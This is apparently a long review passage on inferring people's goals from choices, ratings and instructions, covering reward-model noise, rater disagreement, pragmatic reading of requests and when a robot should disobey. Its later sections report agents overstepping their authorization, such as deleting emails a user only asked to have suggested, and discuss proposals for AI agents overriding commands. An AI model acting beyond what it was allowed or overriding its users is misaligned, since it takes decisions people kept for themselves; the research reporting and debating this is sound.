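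They also proved that an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can reverse the learned reward almost completely. For example, an owner may hardly care whether the cup goes in the bathroom or the kitchen. With β = 1, the owner chooses the bathroom 50.25% of the time if its reward is 0.01 higher than the kitchen's, and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 lower. An error of half a percentage point in the observed behaviour can therefore reverse the learned preference. The theorem also covers rewards with large numbers in them, since shaping can make the numbers large while the choices remain nearly even, so the mistake could matter even when the owner hardly cares.

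Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they also began with a bad case. For any finite set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering, they could construct an imaginary person who differs from the assumed model by as little as we like, yet whose demonstrations lead to a badly wrong reward. That person differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

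For better-behaved people, they proved that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · (average error in the model of the person)

The error in the reward is the distance between the reward's true and inferred parameters, such as the weights on its features. The error in the model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant c reflects how much better the best parameters fit the data than nearby ones do. If c is 0.5 and the model's error is 0.1, the squared error in the reward is at most 0.4 on average, and halving the model's error halves this limit.

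The proof assumes that a single reward fits the data best and that choices satisfy *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that they respond steadily to rewards. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this second assumption, but many of the natural biases they simulated satisfied it.

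These results don't contradict each other, because they concern different situations.

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | Any reward for any step, unless prior knowledge narrows the set | A set in which only one reward fits best |
| Error in the reward | How differently it orders policies | Distance between parameters |
| Guarantee sought | For every possible true reward | On average over data sets, for one true reward |
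| How choices respond to rewards | Almost any way | Steadily, by assumption |

Much of the difference comes from the assumption that there is a single best reward. This assumption excludes the shaped rewards that turn a tiny error in the discount into a large error in the reward. Skalse and Abate object that it fails in most real cases, and that parameters can be close together while the rewards are opposites, as with gaps of 0.01 and −0.01. They also acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee.

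The encouraging guarantee can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on how much a wrong discount can change behaviour. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, that limit is about 7.3, whereas a model that guessed among the four actions at random would be off by at most ln 4, or about 1.4.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. They recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the inferred reward steadily improved. However, the only unknown in the reward was the pad's horizontal position, which left little room for the ambiguities that cause the worst errors.

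A designer can get closer to the hopeful case by restricting the reward to a few features, but only if the restricted set includes the person's true reward. Reward models for chatbots are neural networks, which are not limited to a short list of features. But when raters compare complete responses to one prompt, errors about discounting or the environment cannot arise, so the main remaining question is whether the choice formula describes the raters.

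### Mistakes that reveal preferences

A known bias can reveal a person's preferences, as it did for the over-optimistic person who risked the hole. *Human irrationality* also measured how much a bias can reveal, using a simulated driver merging into traffic. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much speed mattered, so identifying the right one took 2 bits of information. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead.

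| Steps planned ahead | Information about the reward, in bits |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.01 |

The driver who planned 7 steps ahead merged between the other cars whatever the reward, so the merge revealed almost nothing about the reward. The drivers who planned fewer steps ahead also merged if speed mattered little, but left the road to overtake if it mattered enough.

This benefit depends on the right model. When the robot wrongly treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. A short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't considered the larger one further on. A robot using a Boltzmann model infers that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one, and becomes more confident of this each time the person does it.

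The model didn't have to be exact, though. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even treating one form of short-sightedness as another was an improvement. The researchers chose the bias in these simulations, but with real people the robot would have to identify it first.

### Habits and regrets

Some researchers have changed the choice formula itself. Boltzmann rationality treats each mistake as independent of the last, so it can't represent a habit. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the reward is known, Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day. In the paper's alternative, the person chooses a whole policy, with probability proportional to exp(β · J), where J is the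 policy's expected return. Each observed action then makes policies that include it more probable, so the model soon predicts route A.

The change could greatly affect what a robot infers. Suppose β is 1 and the robot doesn't know whether route A is worth 1 more than B or 1 less. If the four walks are independent choices, the evidence favours A by e⁴, or about 55 to 1. If they result from a single choice of habit, and the habits also differ in value by 1, the evidence favours A by only e, or about 2.7 to 1. Similarly, a thousand picks by a rater who always chooses the answer with bullet points may reflect a single choice.

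Laidlaw and Dragan tested their policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. The Boltzmann-rational model predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate many recorded games, although its only human data came from the game in progress, which lasted less than three minutes. Because the researchers already knew the reward, the test shows that the policy model predicts behaviour well, but not that it recovers rewards better.

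In 2022 Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed a different change, for comparisons of short clips. The usual model assumes that raters add up the reward within each clip. They suggested that raters instead judge *regret*, meaning how much a clip falls short of the best the robot could have done. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and delivery has a reward of 10. From the same starting point, one clip shows two steps towards the bathroom and the other shows two steps away from it. Both clips add up to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But the steps towards the bathroom have no regret, while the steps away have a regret of 4, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the steps towards the bathroom, which seems much closer to what people would do. Knox and colleagues found that regret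 also predicted real people's choices better than summed reward did in a simulated delivery task.

For chatbots, the two models often make the same predictions. If raters compare two complete responses to the same prompt, the best possible response is the same for both, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The models make different predictions when raters judge unfinished work, such as the first few steps of an agent's attempt to fix a program.

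### When raters disagree

So far, each choice has come from one person, but reward models usually learn from a pool of raters. If 73% of the pool's choices favour response A, every rater may mildly prefer A, or 73% of raters may firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. In both cases, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward 1 higher than B's.

With three responses, the pool may have no consistent preference at all. Suppose three raters rank them as follows.

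| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

A pool of raters can have circular preferences even when each rater is consistent. For example, the pool may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. The marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in voting in the 18th century. A reward function can't represent such a circle because, as Zeng and colleagues explain, it represents preferences that are *transitive*, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. To fit a two-to-one preference, the Bradley-Terry model must score the preferred response ln 2, or about 0.7, higher than the other. Three such gaps around the circle would make A score 2.1 higher than itself, which is impossible. The model's best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every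 pair, as if the raters had no preferences.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes another method, which drops the reward and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy gives each response a third of the time. It is a fair compromise for the raters as a group, but whichever response a user gets, two of the three raters would have preferred one particular alternative.

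Disagreement can also distort scores when there is no cycle. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues studied *hidden context*, which is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is. They showed that ordinary preference learning then combines the raters' views by the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it wins on average against all the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so B scores higher even though most raters prefer A.

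| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.5 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted model ranks B first and predicts that 58% of choices will favour B over A, although 60% of raters prefer A. Without C in the data, A would rank first, even though C is nobody's favourite. Choosing B is defensible, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40% of raters. But a developer who doesn't know about the two groups makes this compromise without realising it.

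Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign to the developer that raters may disagree. They tested this on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, and used the ranges to make a model less vulnerable to prompts designed to get around its safety training.

Pairwise choices may not reveal what types of rater are in the pool.

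| | Half the raters | The other half | Every pairwise comparison | Everyone's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool X | A, B, C | C, B, A | 50–50 | B |
| Pool Y | B, A, C | C, A, B | 50–50 | A |

The safest compromise is B in pool X and A in pool Y, but the two pools produce identical anonymous comparisons, however many the developer collects. Raheja and Pochhi cite a general result that identifying the mix of preferences among raters requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices. In this example, recording who made each choice would also help, because a rater who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in pool X, but prefers C to B in pool Y.

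### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, but even a single model's choices can be inconsistent. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

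The test did not depend on the exact Bradley-Terry curve. If a model picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that it will pick A over C 88% of the time. If the model's choices come from any single ranking, with independent noise of the same kind for every item, it only has to pick A over C at least 73% of the time. In nearly all cases, the models' choices broke even this weaker rule more than chance would explain. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when the researchers held the wording of the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

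Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several rankings, as though the model picked one of them before each choice. The table gives the effective number of rankings for three of the models. A value of 1 means a single ranking was enough.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
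| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The researchers interpret the mixtures as a sign that models contain plural preferences. This is plausible for moral dilemmas, where human choices also needed about 2.6 rankings. It is less convincing for city populations, which have correct answers. One small model, OLMo 3 7B, needed 4.9 rankings there, which patchy knowledge could explain as easily as plural values. The many entries of 1.0 also suggest that some violations, though statistically clear, were too small for a second ranking to be useful.

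### When the simple model is good enough

The Bradley-Terry model works well when raters share roughly the same ranking and make independent mistakes, and the developer only needs to know which response to a prompt is best. Under these conditions, the exact form of the mistakes matters little, because a better response always has a higher average win rate, and the fitted scores put responses in the same order as their average win rates if raters compare every pair equally often. Tasks such as checking a sum, following a formatting rule and avoiding an obvious factual error probably come close to these conditions.

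The model is much less reliable when the size of a score matters, for instance when a developer weighs helpfulness against safety or combines experts' comparisons with users' clicks. It also can't correct a mistake that most raters make, or show when a middling score comes from two groups with opposite views.

Developers can check for some of these problems with little extra work. Asking a rater the same question twice helps separate noise from disagreement, since a rater with a firm view will give the same answer both times. Having some raters rank three responses can reveal groups of raters that don't show up in pairwise choices. Developers can also estimate β for each kind of task by asking a few questions with known answers.

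## Instructions as evidence about a goal

When the owner tells the household robot to take the cup to the bathroom, the robot can carry out the words literally, or it can work out what goal would lead somebody to say them and act on that goal. The result is usually the same, but not if the cup is full of hot tea or the bathroom floor is flooded. Masked IRL used an instruction to help interpret a demonstration. An instruction is also evidence by itself, because the speaker chose those words over others, and the formulas for human choice apply to words with little change.

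Suppose a user tells a software agent to "delete the log files". The user may want to free disk space, or may want to get rid of the customers' personal details in them. The agent should delete the files in either case, but the goal determines what it should do with the backup copies on another disk. Those copies are a problem only if the user wants the personal details gone, because they contain the same details.

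Suppose the two goals are equally likely at first. A user who wants space would choose these words with probability 0.6. A user who wants privacy would more often say "erase the customer data", and would choose these words with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule,

P(space | words) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

If we swap the two speaker probabilities, the answer becomes 0.25. The words have the same dictionary meaning in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the agent's assumptions about how people talk.

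The more probable goal doesn't always determine the best action. If wrongly deleting the backups carries a loss of 4 and wrongly keeping them a loss of 20, then keeping them has an expected loss of 0.25 × 20 = 5, and deleting them 0.75 × 4 = 3. On these numbers the agent should delete the backups, even though the user probably only wanted space. Whether it has permission to delete them is a separate question.

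### Words as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave a general method for reading human behaviour as evidence about a reward. They treat almost anything a person does to guide a robot as a roughly rational choice from a set of options. The designer has to specify the options and the robot behaviour each one stands for, which they call its *grounding*. When a person switches a robot off, for example, the options are pressing the switch, which stands for the robot staying where it is, and leaving it alone, which stands for whatever the robot was about to do. A press therefore shows that the person prefers the robot to stay still.

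For an instruction, the options are all the things the person could have said. Each sentence stands for the trajectories that fit its words, with equal probability, and the person chooses a sentence with probability proportional to

exp(β · average reward of the trajectories that fit the sentence)

Their example is "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys this instruction, but nobody would give it to a robot they wanted to stand still. Suppose the robot can stay where it is, walk round a pond to a gate, or wade through the pond to the gate. An owner who wants it at the gate and dry assigns these three options rewards of 0, 3 and −3, in that order. An owner who wants it to stay put assigns them 3, 0 and −3.

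| Possible instruction | What the robot might do | Average reward, owner wants it at the gate | Average reward, owner wants it to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay where you are" | Stay | 0 | 3 |
| "Do not go into the water" | Stay or walk round | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Go to the gate" | Walk round or wade | 0 | −1.5 |

With β = 1, an owner who wants the robot at the gate says "Do not go into the water" 69% of the time, and an owner who wants it to stay says it 18% of the time. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, hearing the sentence raises the probability that the owner wants the robot at the gate to 79%. The sentence has an average reward of 1.5 under both goals, so that reward alone can't distinguish them. The evidence comes entirely from the alternatives, because an owner who wanted the robot to stay had a much better sentence available.

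This is a *pragmatic reading*, in which the listener considers why a speaker with a given goal would have chosen these words. A *literal reading* is based only on what the words mean. People often read pragmatically. If somebody says some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that not all are, since the speaker could have said "all". Jeon and colleagues point out that their formula is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard mathematical account of such inferences.

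The weak point is the list of alternative instructions, which the robot has to guess. Suppose the owner gives orders through an app that has no button for "Stay where you are". An owner who wants the robot to stay will then press "Do not go into the water" 95% of the time, and the probability of the gate falls from 79% to 46%. A robot that didn't know the button was missing would still put the probability at 79%, which is too high.

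### The situations an author had in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that even a reward function written by an engineer is only evidence of what the engineer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that produces this behaviour on the terrain she expects, but the robot then comes across lava, which she never thought about. If the written reward defines the goal, the robot has no reason to go around the lava.

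They assume instead that an engineer tends to write a reward that works well in the environment she has in mind. The probability that she writes a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β · true reward the robot earns by following the written one in that environment)

That environment has no lava, so she would have been equally likely to write the same function whether her true reward for lava was −10, 0 or 10. The written reward is therefore good evidence about grass and dirt but no evidence about lava. The robot can use this partial identifiability, described in earlier sections, to work out which parts of its goal nobody has specified.

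One approximation in "Inverse Reward Design" shows how similar interpreting a written reward is to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot calculates how it would behave under the written reward in the environment the engineer expected, treats that behaviour as a set of demonstrations, and infers a reward from them. The more it trusts the engineer, the more demonstrations it treats the behaviour as being worth.

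A robot that knows its reward is uncertain can still be careless. If the reward for crossing lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises its expected reward will cross the lava to save one step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot judge each step by the worst reward that was still plausible. In simulated maps, this robot ran into lava less often than one that followed the written reward, even when the designer had no feature for lava. The task was harder when a classifier first labelled each patch of ground as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

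The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises. The researchers note that it would walk around a giant pot of gold. The method also requires a lot of background knowledge. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the robot has to know before it starts, including the designer's environment, the reward functions the designer could have written and the behaviour each would produce.

An ordinary request comes with no record of the situations its writer had in mind. A manager who writes "answer every customer email today" is presumably thinking of real customers, not a fraudster who asks for a refund to a new account, but an assistant has to guess that from general knowledge of managers and email.

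### What the phrasing adds

MacGlashan's and Fu's groups built systems that used the behaviour paired with a command to learn what reward the command stands for. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) argues that this approach ignores useful evidence in the wording. Suppose a user asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be the most expensive of three. The choice alone suggests that the user may like expensive flights, but naming the airline suggests that they chose the flight for its airline and might still prefer to pay less.

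Their model of the speaker mixes two motives:

P(words) = α · P(words | best flight today) + (1 − α) · P(words | general preferences)

A speaker with α = 1 is entirely nearsighted and says just enough to get the right flight today, while one with α = 0 only describes lasting preferences. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5.

They tested the model on a game in which one person described flights and another booked them. The game produced 2,568 messages, and each speaker had a hidden set of preferences about eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. After reading a speaker's messages, the model had to pick that speaker's favourite from new sets of three flights. It was right 52.8% of the time using only the flights the speaker asked for, 57.8% using only the wording, and 59.1% using both. Guessing would give 33%, and knowing three of the eight preferences exactly would give 60.2%.

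Using both the wording and the requested flight is only slightly better than using the wording alone, and the test games were the 91 in which the players had communicated best. Wording helped most in the early messages, because people begin with the features they feel strongly about. Later they tend to repeat themselves, but each new flight they ask for still adds evidence about the other features.

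Some messages remain unclear whatever the model does. A user who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may be fond of JetBlue or may only be identifying a flight. Even if the model had always relied on the right one of the two sources, its accuracy would have risen to only 62.9%.

### Instructions for today, descriptions for later

How much a speaker should explain depends on how long the listener will have to act alone. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues studied this with a mushroom-picking game in *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022). The speaker can give an instruction, which names one kind of mushroom to pick, or a description, which gives the value of one feature, such as "green is worth 2". The *horizon* is the number of patches the listener will visit with no further advice.

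Suppose a green mushroom is worth 2, a red one 0 and a blue one −2. Spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Mushrooms can also be plain, so there are nine kinds, and each patch has three of them. Today's patch has a spotted red one (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a spotted blue one (−1).

A listener told "Pick the spotted red one" earns 1 today. At a later patch, that listener has a one in three chance of finding a spotted red mushroom and otherwise picks at random, earning 0.25 on average. A listener told "Green is worth 2" has to pick at random today because nothing is green, and earns −0.33 on average. At later patches, that listener earns about 1.29.

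| Horizon | Total reward from the instruction | Total reward from the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patch | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| 2 patches | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| 4 patches | 1.75 | 3.5 |

Instructions suit a listener under close supervision, because the speaker can give a new one at the next patch, while descriptions suit a listener who will act independently.

Sumers and colleagues then had 99 people give tourists a total of 2,772 pieces of advice. Each tourist was about to visit one patch that the adviser could see and 0, 1 or 3 that the adviser could not. Much as the theory predicts, advisers preferred instructions for tourists with a single patch to visit and descriptions for the rest.

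The researchers compared several ways of reading this advice. A literal reader follows an instruction where it can, or accepts the stated value of a feature, and infers nothing more. A pragmatic reader infers which rewards would have led the adviser to give that advice. The table shows the average reward each reader would earn at future patches. Always picking the best mushroom would earn an average of 1.75.

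| Reader | Future reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assuming the same horizon for every adviser (two versions) | 0.83 and 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knowing the true horizon | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, inferring the horizon from the advice | 0.94 |

Inferring the horizon worked very slightly better than knowing it, because people did not adjust their advice to the horizon exactly as the theory predicts. When the researchers let each reader keep learning by picking mushrooms itself, the one that knew the true horizon did best.

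Most of the benefit of pragmatic reading came from instructions. A description already states a preference, but a literal reader learns nothing from an instruction like "pick the spotted red one" that it can use at a patch without spotted red mushrooms. A pragmatic reader learns that spots are probably good, or at least better than the alternatives available that day.

### Reading too much into it

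A listener who reads an instruction pragmatically assumes that the speaker chose the words with care, and finds meanings that aren't there if the speaker didn't. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate this with a robot that watches a person walk and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. The robot already knows that the pavement is allowed. If grass is allowed too, an ordinary walker uses it half the time, while a person who is trying to teach the robot always uses it. So if the robot sees an ordinary walker take the pavement and assumes that the person is teaching, it wrongly takes this as proof that grass is forbidden.

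| The robot's assumption | Chance of taking the pavement if grass is allowed | Chance if grass is forbidden | Robot's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary walker | 50% | 100% | 67% sure that grass is forbidden |
| A teacher | 0% | 100% | Certain that grass is forbidden |

If the grass is allowed and the person was just going for a walk, the robot that assumed the person was teaching is wrongly certain that the grass is forbidden. The opposite mistake, taking a teacher for an ordinary walker, only leaves the robot less sure than it could have been.

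Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share a goal. They call a robot literal if it assumes an ordinary person, and pedagogic (or pragmatic) if it assumes a teacher. If U(person, robot) measures how well a pair does, then

U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, pragmatic)

The three inequalities follow from the definitions. The first holds because the pragmatic robot is the best possible partner for a teacher, the second because a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as an ordinary person does, and the third because the literal robot is the best possible partner for an ordinary person. A robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person therefore does at least as well as one that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher.

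They also used demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the reward slightly more often than the pragmatic one, although the difference was not statistically significant. This was partly because only 70% of these people behaved more like the model of a teacher than the model of an ordinary person. In simulations with the same mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Since the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, real people must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

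A better model of how people behave doesn't always solve this problem, because better predictions can come with worse conclusions about goals, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Milli and Dragan give an example with nine data points, adapted here to the log files. Of nine past users, three wanted disk space and six wanted privacy. One of the three and two of the six said "delete the log files". In an accurate model of the speakers, both groups use these words a third of the time. If the agent also believes that the two goals are equally common, it concludes that a user who says them is equally likely to want either. In fact, two of the three users who said them wanted privacy. A less accurate model, in which users who want privacy say these words two thirds of the time, gives the correct ratio of two to one because its error cancels the agent's mistaken belief about how common the goals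 are.

Sumers and colleagues cite the proof and answer part of it by having their reader infer each speaker's horizon instead of assuming that everyone is thinking ahead. The reader takes an instruction as a sign that the speaker has only today's patch in mind, so it draws narrower conclusions from an instruction than from a description. Milli and Dragan had tried a similar fix, in which the robot estimated how much each person was teaching, but it made no difference. This may be because a person's route across a grid contains fewer clues about their intentions than their choice between an instruction and a description.

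A listener can get other things wrong besides the horizon. Real users write whatever they like, but the mushroom advisers picked their words from menus that the listener knew in full, and adviser and listener agreed on what every phrase meant.

The proof is a reason for caution about how much thought lies behind a person's words, not a reason to do exactly what people say. Milli and Dragan's literal robot still infers a reward from what it sees but does not assume that the person is teaching, whereas the literal reader in the mushroom game makes no inference about the speaker at all. The proof also holds at deeper levels, for example when a person allows for a robot that already expects a teacher.

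### When a robot should disobey

A robot that infers goals will sometimes conclude that an order is a mistake. If an owner who sets the bedroom to 19 degrees every evening types 91 one evening, the robot should not obey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out when disobeying helps. In their model, the person knows the reward and the robot doesn't. The person gives an order at every step, and the robot may follow or ignore it.

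"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that a robot acting on its best estimate of the reward, averaged over the rewards that are still possible, never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The robot should always obey only if the person never gives a wrong order, because then every reward that fits the orders so far makes the latest order the best action. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

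All this assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. The most damaging error in the simulations was a missing feature. Suppose the owner sends the robot the long way round because the cat is asleep in the hall, but the robot's reward function has no feature for cats. The order looks like a mistake because the long route takes longer and has no apparent benefit, so the robot takes the short route and wakes the cat. A robot that lacks a relevant feature can't see the reason for some good orders, so it obeys too little and can do worse than a robot that always obeys.

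A robot whose reward model includes irrelevant features makes the opposite error. It has more ways to explain any order, so it tends to assume the order is sensible and obeys more than it needs to. In the simulations it still did better than a blindly obedient robot, and Milli and colleagues conclude that it's much safer to include too many features than too few.

That advice conflicts with the results of Tien and colleagues, whose robot arm did much better once they removed irrelevant inputs. The difference is probably due to the data. In the obedience simulations, features varied independently of one another, so the robot could not mistake an irrelevant feature for a relevant one for long, whereas a robot learning from Tien's training data could.

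Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to notice that it's missing something. The robot obeys all of its first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether any reward it can represent would make the ordered action the best one. If it often finds none, it keeps obeying, because its own model is probably wrong. The order to avoid the hall would fail this check, because no weight on time alone makes a detour worthwhile. But if the detour were carpeted and the robot had a feature for carpet, it could conclude that the owner likes carpet, and the order would pass the check.

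Researchers in human-robot teamwork have argued more enthusiastically for disobedience. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) starts from guide dogs, which learn to refuse when their handler tells them to walk in front of a car. An agent that disobeys well has to keep track of a standing goal, such as the handler's safety. It then infers the immediate goal of a command and the plan behind it, and checks whether that plan conflicts with either goal. If so, it can propose another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command.

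The guide dog is a convincing example because the danger is obvious and the dog only has to stand still. Another of Mirsky's examples is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. Overriding the user seems much less wise here, because lawyers use odd phrases for good reasons, and a grammar checker that can't represent those reasons has the same problem as the robot that has no feature for cats. Mirsky does recommend starting with settings where the agent and the person fully share a goal, and leaving people with ultimate control.

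### What language models do with a request

Language models are trained on many examples of people meaning slightly more than they say, so they may have learned to infer what is implied without anyone writing down a list of alternative sentences. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) cites some studies that found this ability and others that found large gaps in it, but these studies date from 2023 and 2024 and tested much weaker models than today's. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) describes current models as competent listeners that still often miss what is implied.

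This skill is harder to train than mathematics, because a program can check a sum but not whether a listener has understood a hint. *PragReST* (2026) trains models to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would probably have said if they had intended something else. This is the same reasoning as in the pond example, carried out in words.

Tests with realistic tasks have become more common. *UserBench* (2025) found that, on average, only 20% of answers from models of the time fitted everything the user wanted. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared literal and inferential reading on 64 software and research tasks. In one, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The records show that a payment that times out has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a module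 built exactly as requested will charge customers twice.

Each task has five requirements, which an agent can discover from the project's files and records. The user's first instruction covers at most two of them. Liu and colleagues prompted the models either to treat the instruction as the complete specification or to treat it as evidence and investigate the project. Models with the second prompt met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements, or roughly one or two of the five, but still did worse than models with full instructions. Because the first prompt forbade any inference, the gap between the two prompts shows how much inference helps, not how literally the models interpret instructions by default.

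These tasks differ from the flight and mushroom games, where the speaker knew everything relevant and the listener only had to work out the speaker's preferences. In the payment task, the preference is obvious, since no shop wants to charge its customers twice, but the user lacks a fact about the payment system. Most failures came from poor use of evidence. Agents fixed the one case the user reported without finding the general rule, never opened the relevant record, or ignored their own test output.

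Agents also make the opposite mistake of doing things nobody asked for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. She loses nothing important, and the agent may have judged her wishes correctly, but it made a decision that she had kept for herself.

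They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases of this kind and ran four models on them in several configurations. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The best configuration, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, overstepped in 10.5%, and the worst, with GLM 5.3, in 26.6%. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, because every task is based on a case in which an agent overstepped.

A careful pragmatic reading would have stopped the agent from deleting the emails, so the difference between Liu's agents and Zhang's isn't simply that Liu's infer too little and Zhang's too much. The user said "suggest" when she could just as easily have said "delete", and somebody who wanted the messages gone would probably have said so. Her choice of words is evidence about how much she wanted to delegate as well as about which emails she wanted to keep. In the payment task, checking for an earlier charge is part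 of building a working retry module, and nothing in the user's words suggests that the agent should leave that decision to the user. The log-file case is somewhere in between. The agent may be right that the user wants privacy, but a request to delete the logs doesn't clearly cover the backups, and deleting them is hard to undo.

More reasoning did not help the agents stay within their limits. They overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. They overstepped less often when they consulted the user before finishing (14.0% of runs) than when they didn't (21.6%). The simulated user refused any forbidden action that an agent proposed, so asking could prevent some of these errors. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often in tasks where they were already less likely to overstep.

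## What written instructions leave out

An owner who tells a household robot to "put the glasses away" may mean drinking glasses or spectacles. This instruction is ambiguous because its words have more than one meaning. "Put the cup away" has only one meaning, but if the kitchen has two cupboards and the owner keeps cups in only one, the robot still can't determine which cupboard to use. That instruction is underspecified because the words and the situation together don't settle which action the owner wants.

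*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a property of a request in its context. The word "glasses" is ambiguous, but its meaning is clear in practice if the only glasses in the room are spectacles. Similarly, an instruction that doesn't say which cupboard to use is clear in a kitchen with only one. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request for payment, and the agent pays it. The agent could also have handled the request by rejecting it or asking the user what to do.

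### The gaps in an ordinary request

Suppose a manager asks an agent to "write up last month's sales for the team".

| What is missing | What the instruction leaves open |
|---|---|
| Goal | A one-page summary, or a spreadsheet of every sale? |
| Context | Which of the company's two sales databases is up to date? |
| Constraints | May the report name customers? |
| Trade-offs | Rough figures today, or checked figures tomorrow? |

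Trade-offs are easy to overlook, because a user can name every aim in an instruction without saying how much each one matters. Suppose a user asks for "a cheap, short flight to Rome", and the options are a 9-hour flight for £80 and a 3-hour flight for £200. The shorter flight costs £120 more and saves 6 hours, so it is the better choice only if the user values an hour at more than £20. Abbeel and Ng relied on demonstrations largely because it is hard to specify how much each aim should count.

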